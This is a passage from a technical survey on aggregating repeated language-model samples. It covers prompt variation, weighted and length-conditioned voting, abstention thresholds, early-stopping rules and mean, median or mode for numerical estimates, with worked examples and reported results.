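The prompt's share of the variance depends heavily on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas to prompts and 11% to random sampling. For the number of ideas, prompts account for only 4% and sampling for 34%. Most of the rest comes from the choice of model. Even a small prompt variance matters when there are many calls. With the second pair of figures, the formula gives about three times as much variance for 20 calls on one prompt as for one call on each of 20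 prompts.

The prompt's share of the variation is easy to overestimate. Two prompts with the same answer distribution will usually give different answers when each is sampled only a few times, so part of the apparent prompt effect is sampling noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how small changes to the input affect benchmark results, therefore treats its estimate of the prompt's share as an upper limit.

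Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, removed this noise in a study of models that judge which of two responses is better. They crossed each wording with both orders of the responses and made several calls for every combination. With K wordings and R calls per combination, the simple estimate of prompt variance is too high by

(K − 1)/(2KR) × call variance

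where the call variance is the probability that two calls with the same wording and order disagree. The researchers estimated that probability from pairs of separate calls and subtracted the excess. As a check, they gave different labels to prompts that were in fact identical. The simple method found a prompt variance of 0.041, while the corrected estimate was −0.005, close to the true value of zero.

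The correction showed an effect of temperature that the simple method missed. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to 0, the call variance fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the prompt variance rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The simple estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures because the fall in call variance offset the rise in prompt variance. The same pattern appeared on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings.

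For example, one wording might make the model choose response A 73% of the time at temperature 1, while another makes it choose A 27% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the softmax turns these probabilities into 99.3% and 0.7%. Two calls will then almost always agree if they use the same wording and disagree if they use different ones. Somebody who repeats only one wording at a low temperature will see very consistent answers and no sign that the wording determined them.

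Balancing the order of the responses can also produce ties. Feng and colleagues tested votes with two wordings, each in both orders. If the model always prefers whichever response comes first, the vote ends two to two. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of ties from 19% to 39%. In 905 of 929 ties at temperature 0 across five datasets, the model chose the first response in all four calls. Balancing removed the position error, but the model showed no other preference that could decide the vote.

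The effect of lowering the temperature then depends heavily on the rule for ties. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 points when a tie counted as no decision and raised it by 8.0 points when a coin flip settled the tie. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is. On 120 new items, a single call was about 2.5 points more accurate than the four-call vote, averaged across two judges and different temperatures and tie rules.

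Four calls could also use four different wordings, two in each order. According to Feng and colleagues' formula, this is better than using two wordings, each in both orders, if the wordings differ more in their overall effect than in how strongly they favour a position. In practice the choice made little difference. In ten settings, the design that looked better beforehand was within 1.8 points of either alternative.

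### Identical and varied prompts with the same number of calls

A fair test of prompt variation compares it with the same number of identical calls. It also has to separate the benefit of mixing prompts from the benefit of using better ones. *Dipper* (2024) reports such a comparison for reasoning tasks, with seven calls in each case:

| Seven calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, seven times | 55.76% |
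| One of seven other prompts, seven times (average over the seven) | 56.55% |
| Each of the seven other prompts once | 57.31% |

The varied prompts beat the standard one by 1.55 points. About half of that gain came from the new prompts being better on average, and mixing them added the other 0.76 points.

Mixing wordings had a clearer benefit in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025). Gemma 3 27B, an open model, rated the research quality of 2,780 journal articles from one to four stars, and the study compared its rankings with one expert's. Each ranking used the average of ten scores per article, either from one wording or from several equivalent ones. Mixed wordings correlated better with the expert than single wordings did on average in all 15 groups with complete data, and better than the best single wording in 11 of them.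 In one group, the correlation was 0.348 for the average single wording, 0.357 for the best and 0.373 for the mixture.

Identical calls helped so little because the sampling variance in this task was tiny. When the model received the same request from that group again, it changed only about 3% of its scores, so most of the ten calls repeated an earlier answer. The study also reports much larger gains for other models, such as a rise from 0.257 to 0.417 for DeepSeek R1 32B, but these compare an average over 58 wordings with a single call on the best wording.

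Results on legal documents are much less encouraging. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They made 12 identical requests for each of 30 contracts, and another 12 in four different forms. These forms showed the statement alone or among 17 statements, and asked for one answer or for all 17, with the tested statement first or last. The table shows the average accuracy of one call and of a three-call vote. Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a list of options without writing text.

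| Model | Identical, one call | Identical, vote | Varied, one call | Varied, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 80.56% | 80.15% | 79.17% | 80.00% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.67% | 81.76% | 77.78% | 77.96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.50% | 82.91% | 85.28% | 85.86% |

Voting changed accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 points with identical requests and raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points with varied ones, but all eight confidence intervals include zero. These gains don't include the effect of varying the request on the accuracy of single calls. GPT-5.6 Terra gained slightly from voting over varied requests, but that vote was 3.8 points less accurate than its vote over identical ones, a difference of about one contract out of 30.

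A larger sample of 93 further contracts did not confirm a benefit. Voting over varied requests changed accuracy by −1.02, +0.36, −0.65 and −0.63 points. Much of the error persisted however the request was worded. Jev gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on 17 of the contracts, which accounted for 74% of its errors. Contracts with the same wrong answer every time accounted for 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors. The varied votes also cost more, because some forms of the request asked for 17 answers instead of one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, three varied calls cost 2.3 times as much as three identical ones.

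Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested reordering on 1,700 multiple-choice questions. They sent each question eight times in its original order and compared this with eight different orders. Jev gave more than one answer on a share of questions about 26 points higher with reordering than with identical requests. Yet a vote over the eight orders was only about one point more accurate than a single call, and not clearly different in accuracy from a vote over eight identical requests.

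Many of the extra changes were from one wrong answer to another. On more than half of the law questions where Jev's choice changed, it never gave the correct answer, so voting could not produce it. Agreement was not reliable evidence of correctness, since 37% to 38% of the answers that Jev gave in all eight orders were wrong, compared with 18% to 22% for six models that generate text.

Reordering is most clearly useful when a model gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, an open imitation of Jev, gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on every question, so voting over them could not change the answer. Voting over eight different orders was 0.74 points more accurate than a single call, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.31.

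### Different worked examples at different temperatures

Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, had Llama 3.1 8B predict the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews from their text. The model made five predictions per review, each with a different example review and its rating in the prompt, and Niimi took the median. The examples were either random or representative. To find representative ones, Niimi sorted the available reviews into five groups by meaning and took the most central review from each. The errors in the table are root mean square errors in stars.

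| Examples | Temperature | Single predictions, average error | Median of five, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.629 | 0.584 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.880 | 0.572 |
| Representative | 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.593 |
| Representative | 1.5 | 0.887 | 0.512 |

The higher temperature made single predictions much worse but the median better, especially with representative examples. One of those examples led to an average error of almost two stars at temperature 1.5, but the median still did better than the best single example. The experiment can't show how much of this came from varying the examples, because it didn't compare the results with five predictions from the same example. It also used only one set of five examples of each type, so the advantage of representative examples may be specific to those ten reviews.

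### Asking a hard question in many ways

For forecasts and other judgement questions, the essay *Opinion Fuzzing* proposes varying the prompt on a much larger scale. Its example is the probability that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. The user writes 20 wordings, combines each with four personas, such as an energy policy analyst and a climate technology investor, and sends all 80 prompts to five models. The essay puts the cost of the 400 calls at $0.11 to $3.80, depending on the model. With a single model, the same design needs 80 calls.

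The user then looks at the pattern of the answers as well as their average. In the essay's invented results, the median is 62% and the answers range from 35% to 85%. Asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimate by about 12 points. A more elaborate version starts with 50 varied calls, has a model look for unusual patterns, and uses 300 more calls to investigate them.

The essay doesn't test whether varying the prompt makes forecasts more accurate. It cites a survey in which 76% of the prize winners in a forecasting contest for AI systems merged repeated calls by taking their mean or median. This supports merging in general, but not the use of many wordings or personas. The essay also cautions that simulated personas may not reproduce the disagreements of real experts.

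Its results would still be useful, because a user who asked only whether the target is achievable would not know that another wording gives a much lower number. But the 12 points are a difference from the other wordings, not from the truth. Without a known outcome, the user can't tell which wording is biased, and the range from 35% to 85% has no stated probability of containing the right answer.

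### Weak prompts and equal weights

Adding prompts can also add error. The variance formula assumes all prompts come from the same pool, so none is known to be worse than the others. If nine wordings are accurate on average and a tenth raises the answer by 20, using all ten makes the average 2 too high. In the study of journal articles, scores from wordings that asked for the lowest score an article might get had a correlation of 0.331 with the expert's scores after mixing, compared with 0.373 for similar wordings without that request.

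A faulty prompt can have a much larger effect than any paraphrase. Messing tested five prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Four of them gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in scores. The fifth did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt and requires all versions to keep the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. Personas may not meet this requirement, because asking what an investor would predict is a slightly different task from asking what will happen.

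A bad wording can also spoil a vote that most wordings would get right. Suppose three wordings of a yes-or-no question give the correct answer with probabilities of 55%, 55% and 20%. A large vote using either of the first two is right, but a large vote split evenly across all three is wrong, because the average probability is 43%. Taking a separate vote for each wording and then a majority of the three winners would give the correct answer. With probabilities of 45%, 45% and 90%, however, that method fails, while pooling all the samples gives the correct answer.

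Giving every prompt the same weight doesn't make the result neutral either, because the result then depends on how many prompts of each kind the user wrote. If "achievable" raises the estimate in the solar question by 12 points, the average rises by 0.6 points when one wording in 20 contains the word, and by 9 points when 15 do. Averaging the wordings with and without the word separately, then averaging the two results, gives a rise of 6 points in both cases. This stops near-duplicates from dominating, but someone still has to decide how to group the wordings.

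A user can test the prompts on questions with known answers and drop the worst, but the results may hold for only one model. Across the 58 prompts in the study of journal articles, those that worked best for Gemma 3 tended to work worst for GPT-4.1 mini (a correlation of −0.68).

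## Weighting votes, withholding answers and stopping early

A plain vote counts every sample equally, always returns an answer and always draws the same number of samples. Users can instead give some samples more weight, return no answer when the samples disagree too much, or stop sampling once the result looks settled.

### Votes with different weights

A weighted vote adds up weights instead of counting samples:

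â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here wᵢ is the weight of sample i, and equal weights give the plain vote. Suppose five samples answer an arithmetic question as follows.

| Sample | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.8 |

The answer 12 wins the plain vote by three to two, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.0.

In a weighted vote with many samples, each answer's share is proportional to its probability times the average weight of its samples. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, the correct one wins when its samples weigh, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as the wrong answer's. Good weights can therefore overturn a wrong majority, which drawing more samples would only make more certain, though bad weights can also overturn a correct one.

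Weights also make votes with few samples more reliable. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives the example of a two-answer question on which a model is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but seven are enough if correct samples get twice the weight of wrong ones.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The same paper tested three sources of weights. The first is the probability of the whole text, adjusted for length. The second is a confidence rating that the model writes after its answer, either as a 0 or 1 or as a number up to 100. For the third, called P(True), the model also rates its answer 0 or 1, but the weight is the probability of the token "1" instead of the token the model picks. The rating adds about 20 tokens to the prompt and little new text, which is small compared with a chain of thought of several hundred tokens.

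Different samples often have very similar raw scores, so the method spreads them out by using them as the logits in a softmax. The softmax temperature, T, is separate from the sampling temperature. A very high T gives all samples the same weight, and a very low one gives nearly all the weight to the most confident sample. The researchers chose T using the known answers to a tenth of the questions. Without the softmax, P(True) saved much less computation.

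They tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and a set of varied reasoning puzzles. The table shows how many samples a plain vote needed, on average, to match a weighted vote over 10 samples. The middle column shows the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong sample for the same question, in which the right sample scored higher.

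| Source of the weight | Right sample scored higher | Plain samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rating, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Written rating up to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the text | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Weighting votes by P(True) saved 46% of the samples. The gain looks much smaller when the number of samples is fixed at 10, where the weights raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms.

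A confidence score can be accurate and still useless as a weight. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.05 on the hard ones. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but all samples for the same question get the same weight, so the weighted vote has the same winner as the plain one. Weighting helps only if the scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. The 0-or-1 rating had the smallest calibration error of the four and was the least useful for voting.

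### Finding the weak point in a chain of thought

DeepConf, a method by Fu and colleagues, weights votes using token probabilities. At each step, it averages the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and reverses the sign to get a score. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others in the group are then very unlikely.

Weighting votes by the average of this score over the whole text changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.4 percentage points in 14 combinations of model and benchmark with 512 samples. One bad step can ruin a solution without noticeably lowering an average over thousands of tokens. The researchers therefore also scored each sample by its least confident stretches or by its last 2,048 tokens, and counted only the votes from the most confident tenth of the samples.

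This filter beat the plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations when it used scores from the last 2,048 tokens. It raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025. But it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT, which the researchers attribute to high confidence in wrong solutions. Keeping the top 90% of samples was safer but usually gained less.

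DeepConf can also save tokens while the model is still writing. It completes 16 samples and uses them to set a minimum confidence. It cuts off any later sample whose confidence over a 2,048-token window falls below that minimum, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the total weight. On four mathematics exams, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 samples. The largest saving was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, from 323 million tokens to 49 million, with accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1% for the plain vote. Accuracy fell in three of the 12 settings, always by less than one point.

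### Shorter solutions count more

Many hosted models don't provide token probabilities, but anyone can measure the length of a visible chain of thought. Several studies have found that a model's longer solutions are more often wrong. A stuck model tends to repeat itself, and a longer solution has more steps that can fail. Training may contribute too, since one common reinforcement learning algorithm divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so long wrong answers are penalized less.

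In October 2026, Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, turned this tendency into a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁ℓ))

Here ℓ is the sample's length in standard deviations above the average. The method calculates the average and standard deviation from the first question's samples and keeps them fixed. It starts with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1, so a sample of average length has a weight of 0.50, one a standard deviation shorter has 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer has 0.27.

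The method adjusts w₀ and w₁ with each new question, without using the correct answer. It takes a plain vote, labels the winner correct and all other answers wrong, and fits the curve to those labels before taking the weighted vote. It therefore learns which lengths are typical of winning answers, and these are typical of correct answers only if the plain vote is usually right.

| Models and benchmarks | Samples | Plain vote | Length-weighted |
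|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, AIME and GPQA Diamond | 16 | 57.1% | 58.9% |
| Three reasoning models, AIME and GPQA Diamond | 4 | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| Four smaller models, three sets of word problems and mathematics | 10 | 56.7% | 62.4% |

The weighted vote scored higher in 28 of the 34 comparisons and lower in five. In the worst loss, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus fell from 93.3% to 79.4% on half of AIME 2025, or about two of 15 questions. The fixed starting curve produced about two thirds of the average gain, so the adjustment matters less than the basic preference for short answers.

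The gains in the first and last rows are less certain than they look, because the plain-vote figures come from earlier papers. The two methods therefore counted different samples, and part of each gain may come from how each team ran the models. In a separate test on three mathematics exams, Parascandolo and colleagues ran both votes themselves, and length weighting had the higher average for both models with every number of samples from 3 to 10.

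Taking only the shortest of 16 samples worked less well. It averaged 50.5% in the first group, compared with 57.1% for the plain vote, because many long solutions are correct.

### Withholding an answer when the samples disagree

A user who doesn't need an answer to every question can set a threshold, such as 8 votes out of 10, and return nothing if no answer reaches it. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues analyse this rule with two numbers for each question. Bewilderment, η, is the probability that a sample gives neither the correct answer nor the most common wrong one. Deceptiveness, δ, is the share of the remaining probability that goes to that wrong answer. So

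P(correct) = (1 − η)(1 − δ) and P(most common wrong answer) = (1 − η)δ

Without a threshold, a vote over very many samples gives the right answer if δ is below one half, and η only affects how many samples are needed. A threshold filters out bewildering questions, on which no answer gets many votes, but it can't filter out questions that are very deceptive and only slightly bewildering.

Suppose that on 70% of questions, a model gives the correct answer 90% of the time. On the other 30%, one wrong answer is more common than any other, and the remaining answers almost never repeat. A plain vote over 10 samples is right on about 70% of all questions. The table shows the results with a threshold of 8 votes.

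| Probability of the favourite wrong answer | Questions answered | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 70% |

The threshold works well in the first row because the model is less consistent when it is wrong. In the second row, the model is equally consistent whether it is right or wrong, so the threshold removes the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones.

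Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues measured the share of returned answers that were right, which they call trust. With strict thresholds, trust rose from 61% to 88% when Llama 3 70B multiplied numbers without showing its work, and from 48% to 65% on longer arithmetic expressions. When the 8-billion-parameter version read 500 heart examination reports, trust rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, from 85% to 94% for the narrowing of a valve and from 70% to 93% for its leakage. A higher threshold cannot increase the number of correct answers returned, so these gains come entirely from leaving questions unanswered.

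In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of such gains. Their method draws up to 16 samples and gives no answer if these don't establish a clear enough gap between the two leading answers. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B on 80 questions from each of two benchmarks.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over 16, all questions | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Questions BARS answered | 65 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
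| Accuracy on those questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Unanswered questions the plain vote got right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

The plain vote got 65% of the unanswered MATH questions right, although the paper's abstract describes them as ones the model can't solve. Leaving them unanswered avoided 14 wrong answers and lost 26 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good. With so few questions, the gains in accuracy could be due to chance.

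### Agreement as a measure of confidence

A threshold treats the vote share as a sign of how likely the answer is to be right. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested this idea with 11 models, nine reasoning datasets and 40 samples per question. They compared three measures:

- Agreement is the vote share of the leading answer.
- The entropy measure is 1 − H/ln m, where H is the entropy of the vote shares and m is the number of different answers.
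- The first-second distance is the leader's vote share minus the runner-up's, which estimates the margin.

If one answer has 50% of the votes and another has 49%, agreement is 0.50 but the distance is only 0.01. If the other half is instead spread evenly over nine answers, agreement is still 0.50 but the distance is 0.44.

The researchers scored each measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For GPT-4, the three measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 when the model described its confidence in words and 0.181 when it gave a percentage. For the largest LLaMA model, agreement scored 0.154 and token probabilities scored 0.252. No single measure was best for every model. Three to five samples were enough for a notable improvement. These models are several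 generations old, so the ranking is more likely to hold for current models than the exact scores are.

Samples can agree unanimously on a wrong answer, and drawing more of them only makes that answer look more certain. An answer with a probability of 90% appears in all of 10 samples 35% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. When Song and colleagues tested Jev with the options in eight different orders, more than a third of the answers it gave in all eight were wrong.

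To turn a vote share into a probability of being right, a user needs similar questions with known answers. Mouzouni (2026), *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, counts how many of n such questions have an acceptable most frequent answer and divides by n + 1. The results ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are averages for a whole task, so someone who wants a threshold could make the same count separately for questions where the top answer received 8, 9 and 10 votes out of 10. Asking another model to check the answers was a poor substitute, since a single call to a judge model approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers.

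### What extra samples cost

Each extra sample costs about as much as the one before but usually adds less accuracy. In the tests of BARS, plain votes on the 80 MATH questions gave these results:

| Samples per question | Correct answers | Extra samples per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | |
| 4 | 50 | 22 |
| 8 | 56 | 53 |
| 16 | 59 | 213 |

On GSM8K, going from 8 samples to 16 made no difference. Most of these samples go to questions whose result is already clear, so a rule that stops sampling early on those questions can save many samples.

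*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) studies a rule that stops sampling once the leading answer is so far ahead that no other could catch up, even with all the remaining votes, so the result always matches the full vote. With a limit of 16 samples, this saved 28% to 30% of the calls. The rule doesn't assume that samples are independent, but its savings are limited. If the margin is m, the lead after n of N samples is about mn, which exceeds the N − n remaining samples when n is about N/(1 + m). The saving is therefore m/(1 + m), which is one third for a margin of 0.5 and one half when every sample agrees.

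### Stopping when the leader is unlikely to lose

A stopping rule can save more samples if it accepts a small risk of changing the result. Adaptive-Consistency introduced this approach in 2023. It uses the answers so far to calculate the probability that the current leader is the right one to stop on, as described in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026).

A simple version compares only the leader, with a votes, and the runner-up, with b. Before any votes come in, it treats every possible split between the two as equally likely. The probability that the leader is really the more likely answer is then the probability of at most a heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the rule stops at 95%, and the samples arrive in this order:

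| Sample | Answer | Votes for A, B, C | Probability that A is ahead of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 75.0% |
| 2 | A | 2, 0, 0 | 87.5% |
| 3 | B | 2, 1, 0 | 68.8% |
| 4 | A | 3, 1, 0 | 81.3% |
| 5 | A | 4, 1, 0 | 89.1% |
| 6 | C | 4, 1, 1 | 89.1% |
| 7 | A | 5, 1, 1 | 93.8% |
| 8 | A | 6, 1, 1 | 96.5% |

The rule stops after eight samples and returns A. If the first four samples had all been A, the probability would have reached 96.9% and it would have stopped there. With a limit of 16 samples, Li and Li's exact rule would need at least two more after the eighth.

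Early-stopping self-consistency, from 2024, checks a short window of samples and stops sampling when they agree. Liu and colleagues applied it and several other rules to the 16 samples per question they had drawn for BARS.

| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Average samples | MATH accuracy | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 samples | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |
| Early stopping, window of 2 | 88.8% | 2.8 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
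| Early stopping, window of 3 | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS, answering every question | 88.8% | 7.7 | 73.8% | 11.8 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 88.8% | 15.8 | 73.8% | 15.8 |

With a window of three, the 2024 rule matched the full vote's accuracy using 62% to 73% fewer samples. BARS needed nearly twice as many samples as the 2024 rule to reach the same accuracy. The last rule guarantees a limit on its error rate but saved almost no samples.

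Stopping early saves computation but can take longer. Sixteen samples drawn at the same time take only as long as the slowest one, while checking after every sample means drawing them one at a time. Drawing samples in small batches and checking after each batch is a compromise.

### Guarantees about the most likely answer

The 95% in the worked run does not limit the error rate to 5% on every question. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%. There is a 4.1% chance that the first four samples all give the less likely answer, and the rule has many later chances to stop on that answer. A guarantee has to account for every point at which the rule could stop.

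CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, tests whether an answer the user names in advance is the model's most likely answer. It works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. Each sample that gives the named answer multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each that gives its closest rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the rival is at least as likely as the named answer, the stake can't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With λ = 0.5, twelve votes for the named answer and one for the rival are enough to reach 60. CITE combines several values of λ.

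The method also has to rule out a likely answer that hasn't appeared yet. It calculates a lower limit for the probability of the named answer and an upper limit for that of any unseen answer, and stops only when the lower limit exceeds the upper one. Each limit also has at most a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong, which brings the total to at most 5%.

On emergency-room cases, Qwen3-30B gave the same answer so often that CITE confirmed the most common answer at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation with more varied answers, CITE needed about 234 samples. The guarantee applies only if the user chooses which answer to test without looking at the samples used in the test. For example, the user can take the most common answer from a small first batch and test it on new samples.

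Other guarantees require more samples. Mouzouni's rule can't stop before 53 samples at a 5% error level, even if all of them agree, so Mouzouni concludes that it saves nothing at the usual sample counts. Liu and colleagues calculate that the guaranteed version of BARS needs at least 1,600 samples for a margin of 0.4, and they used a version without the guarantee for their tests on real questions. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that a rule similar to the one in the worked run finds the most likely answer with a probability as close to 100% as desired, if the stopping threshold and the maximum number of samples are high enough.

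All these guarantees concern the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. Li and Li examined stored samples from Llama-3-70B on MATH and found that increasing the number of samples per question from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of questions with at least one correct sample from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%. On most of the questions the vote got wrong, a stopping rule that always found the model's most likely answer would also have returned a wrong answer.

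## Combining numerical estimates by mean, median or mode

A majority vote works badly when the answer is a number that the model has to estimate, because only identical answers are counted together, and 70 and 71 count as separate answers. Suppose seven samples are 50, 50, 69, 70, 71, 72 and 73. The vote returns 50, although the other five samples are all within 2 of 71. Rounding to the nearest ten before counting would let 70 win by five votes to two, but the result then depends on where the boundaries between the groups fall.

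Sometimes no answer repeats, and a vote can only pick one at random. Chuang and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B 30 times how many marbles fill a one-cup measure and got 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. The median was 81, and the true number is 62. A vote can do even worse when an answer does repeat. When Mistral-7B estimated Tesla's revenue for the first quarter of 2024, which was $21.3 billion, its most frequent answer was 0, which it gave in nine of 30 samples after concluding that it couldn't know.

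### Four summaries of five guesses

Suppose the five sampled answers to the marbles question are 50, 50, 70, 90 and 1,000. The mode is the most frequent value, which is what a majority vote returns. The median is the middle value after sorting, and the mean is the sum divided by five. Averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back gives the geometric mean.

| Summary | Result | Error if the truth is 62 | Error measure it suits |
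|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 50 | 12 | Exactly right or wrong |
| Median | 70 | 8 | Absolute error |
| Geometric mean | 110 | 48 | Squared error of the logarithm |
| Mean | 252 | 190 | Squared error |

If the last guess were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the mean would rise to 2,052 and the geometric mean to 174, while the median and mode would stay the same. The geometric mean also requires positive numbers, and a single 0 among the samples would make it 0.

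In the last column, each of the five guesses is assumed equally likely to be the truth, and the best single number c is the one with the lowest expected error. The sum of squared distances Σ(xᵢ − c)² is smallest at the mean, where its derivative is zero. Moving c slightly to the right increases its distance from every guess on its left and reduces its distance from every guess on its right by the same amount. The sum of absolute distances therefore stops falling when equally many guesses lie on each side, which is at the median. The geometric mean treats an estimate of double the true value as equally wrong as an estimate of half the true value. The mode is the most likely to be exactly right.

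All this assumes that the samples fairly represent what the true value might be. If the guess of 1,000 comes from a mistake with units, that mistake has a large effect on the mean, and the median is the better choice even when the goal is to minimize squared error.

Many studies report relative error, the absolute error divided by the true value. This measure favours low estimates, because an estimate between zero and the truth is at most 100% wrong, while an overestimate can be wrong by any percentage. For the five guesses above, the number with the lowest expected relative error is 50, which is below the median.

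### When the mean beats a single guess

The absolute error of the mean is never larger than the average absolute error of the guesses:

|x̄ − t| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − t|

The gain from averaging n guesses depends on two quantities. U is the total amount by which guesses exceed the true value, divided by n, and D is the total amount by which guesses fall below it, divided by n. The average absolute error of a single guess is U + D, and the absolute error of the mean is |U − D|, so averaging reduces the error by twice the smaller of U and D. If all the guesses lie on the same side of the true value, U or D is zero and averaging gains nothing.

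The guesses 80, 90 and 130 have a mean of 100. If the truth is 100, the guesses are off by 20 on average and the mean is exactly right. If the truth is 70, the guesses are off by 30 on average, and so is the mean. The mean's error is never larger than the average error of the guesses, but it can be larger than the error of the best guess, which in the second case is only 10.

The median has a weaker guarantee than the mean. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 100, 100, 130, 130 and 130, the guesses are off by 18 on average and the mean is also off by 18, but the median is off by 30. The median's error can approach but not exceed twice the average error of the guesses, because at least half of the guesses are at least as far from the truth as the median is.

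With squared error, averaging gains something whenever the guesses differ at all, even if they are all too high:

average squared error of the guesses = squared error of the mean + variance of the guesses

When the true value is 70, the three guesses have an average squared error of 1,367, while their mean has a squared error of 900. The mean therefore always beats the average sample on squared error, but it may show no gain on absolute error in the same data.

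Social scientists call this equation the diversity prediction theorem, where the variance is the "diversity" of a crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* warns against concluding from it that more varied guesses make a better crowd. The equation is an identity, so its terms can't change independently of one another. Adding pure noise to every sample, for instance, increases the variance but increases the average error of the samples slightly more, so the mean gets worse. The paper cites forecasting data in which crowds with more spread had larger errors.

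### The correlation floor

Across many questions, the gain from averaging depends on how strongly the errors of two samples for the same question are correlated. Let σ² be the variance of one sample's error and ρ the correlation. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean's error:

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

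The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the variance approaches ρσ² but never falls below it. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of a single sample's variance.

| Samples averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 30 | 3% | 23% | 52% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 50% |

Separate calls with the same prompt are independent draws, but their errors correlate because samples for the same question share an error that differs from question to question. If a model's estimates centre on a number that is too high for one question and too low for another, two samples for the same question tend to be wrong in the same direction. The floor ρσ² is the variance of that shared error. A bias that is the same on every question adds further error.

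The formula also implies that the mean of n samples achieves 1 − 1/n of the reduction in squared error possible with unlimited samples, whatever the correlation. Five samples achieve 80% of that reduction and ten achieve 90%, so sampling beyond ten can add only the remaining 10%.

### Ten models guess at marbles, sales and votes

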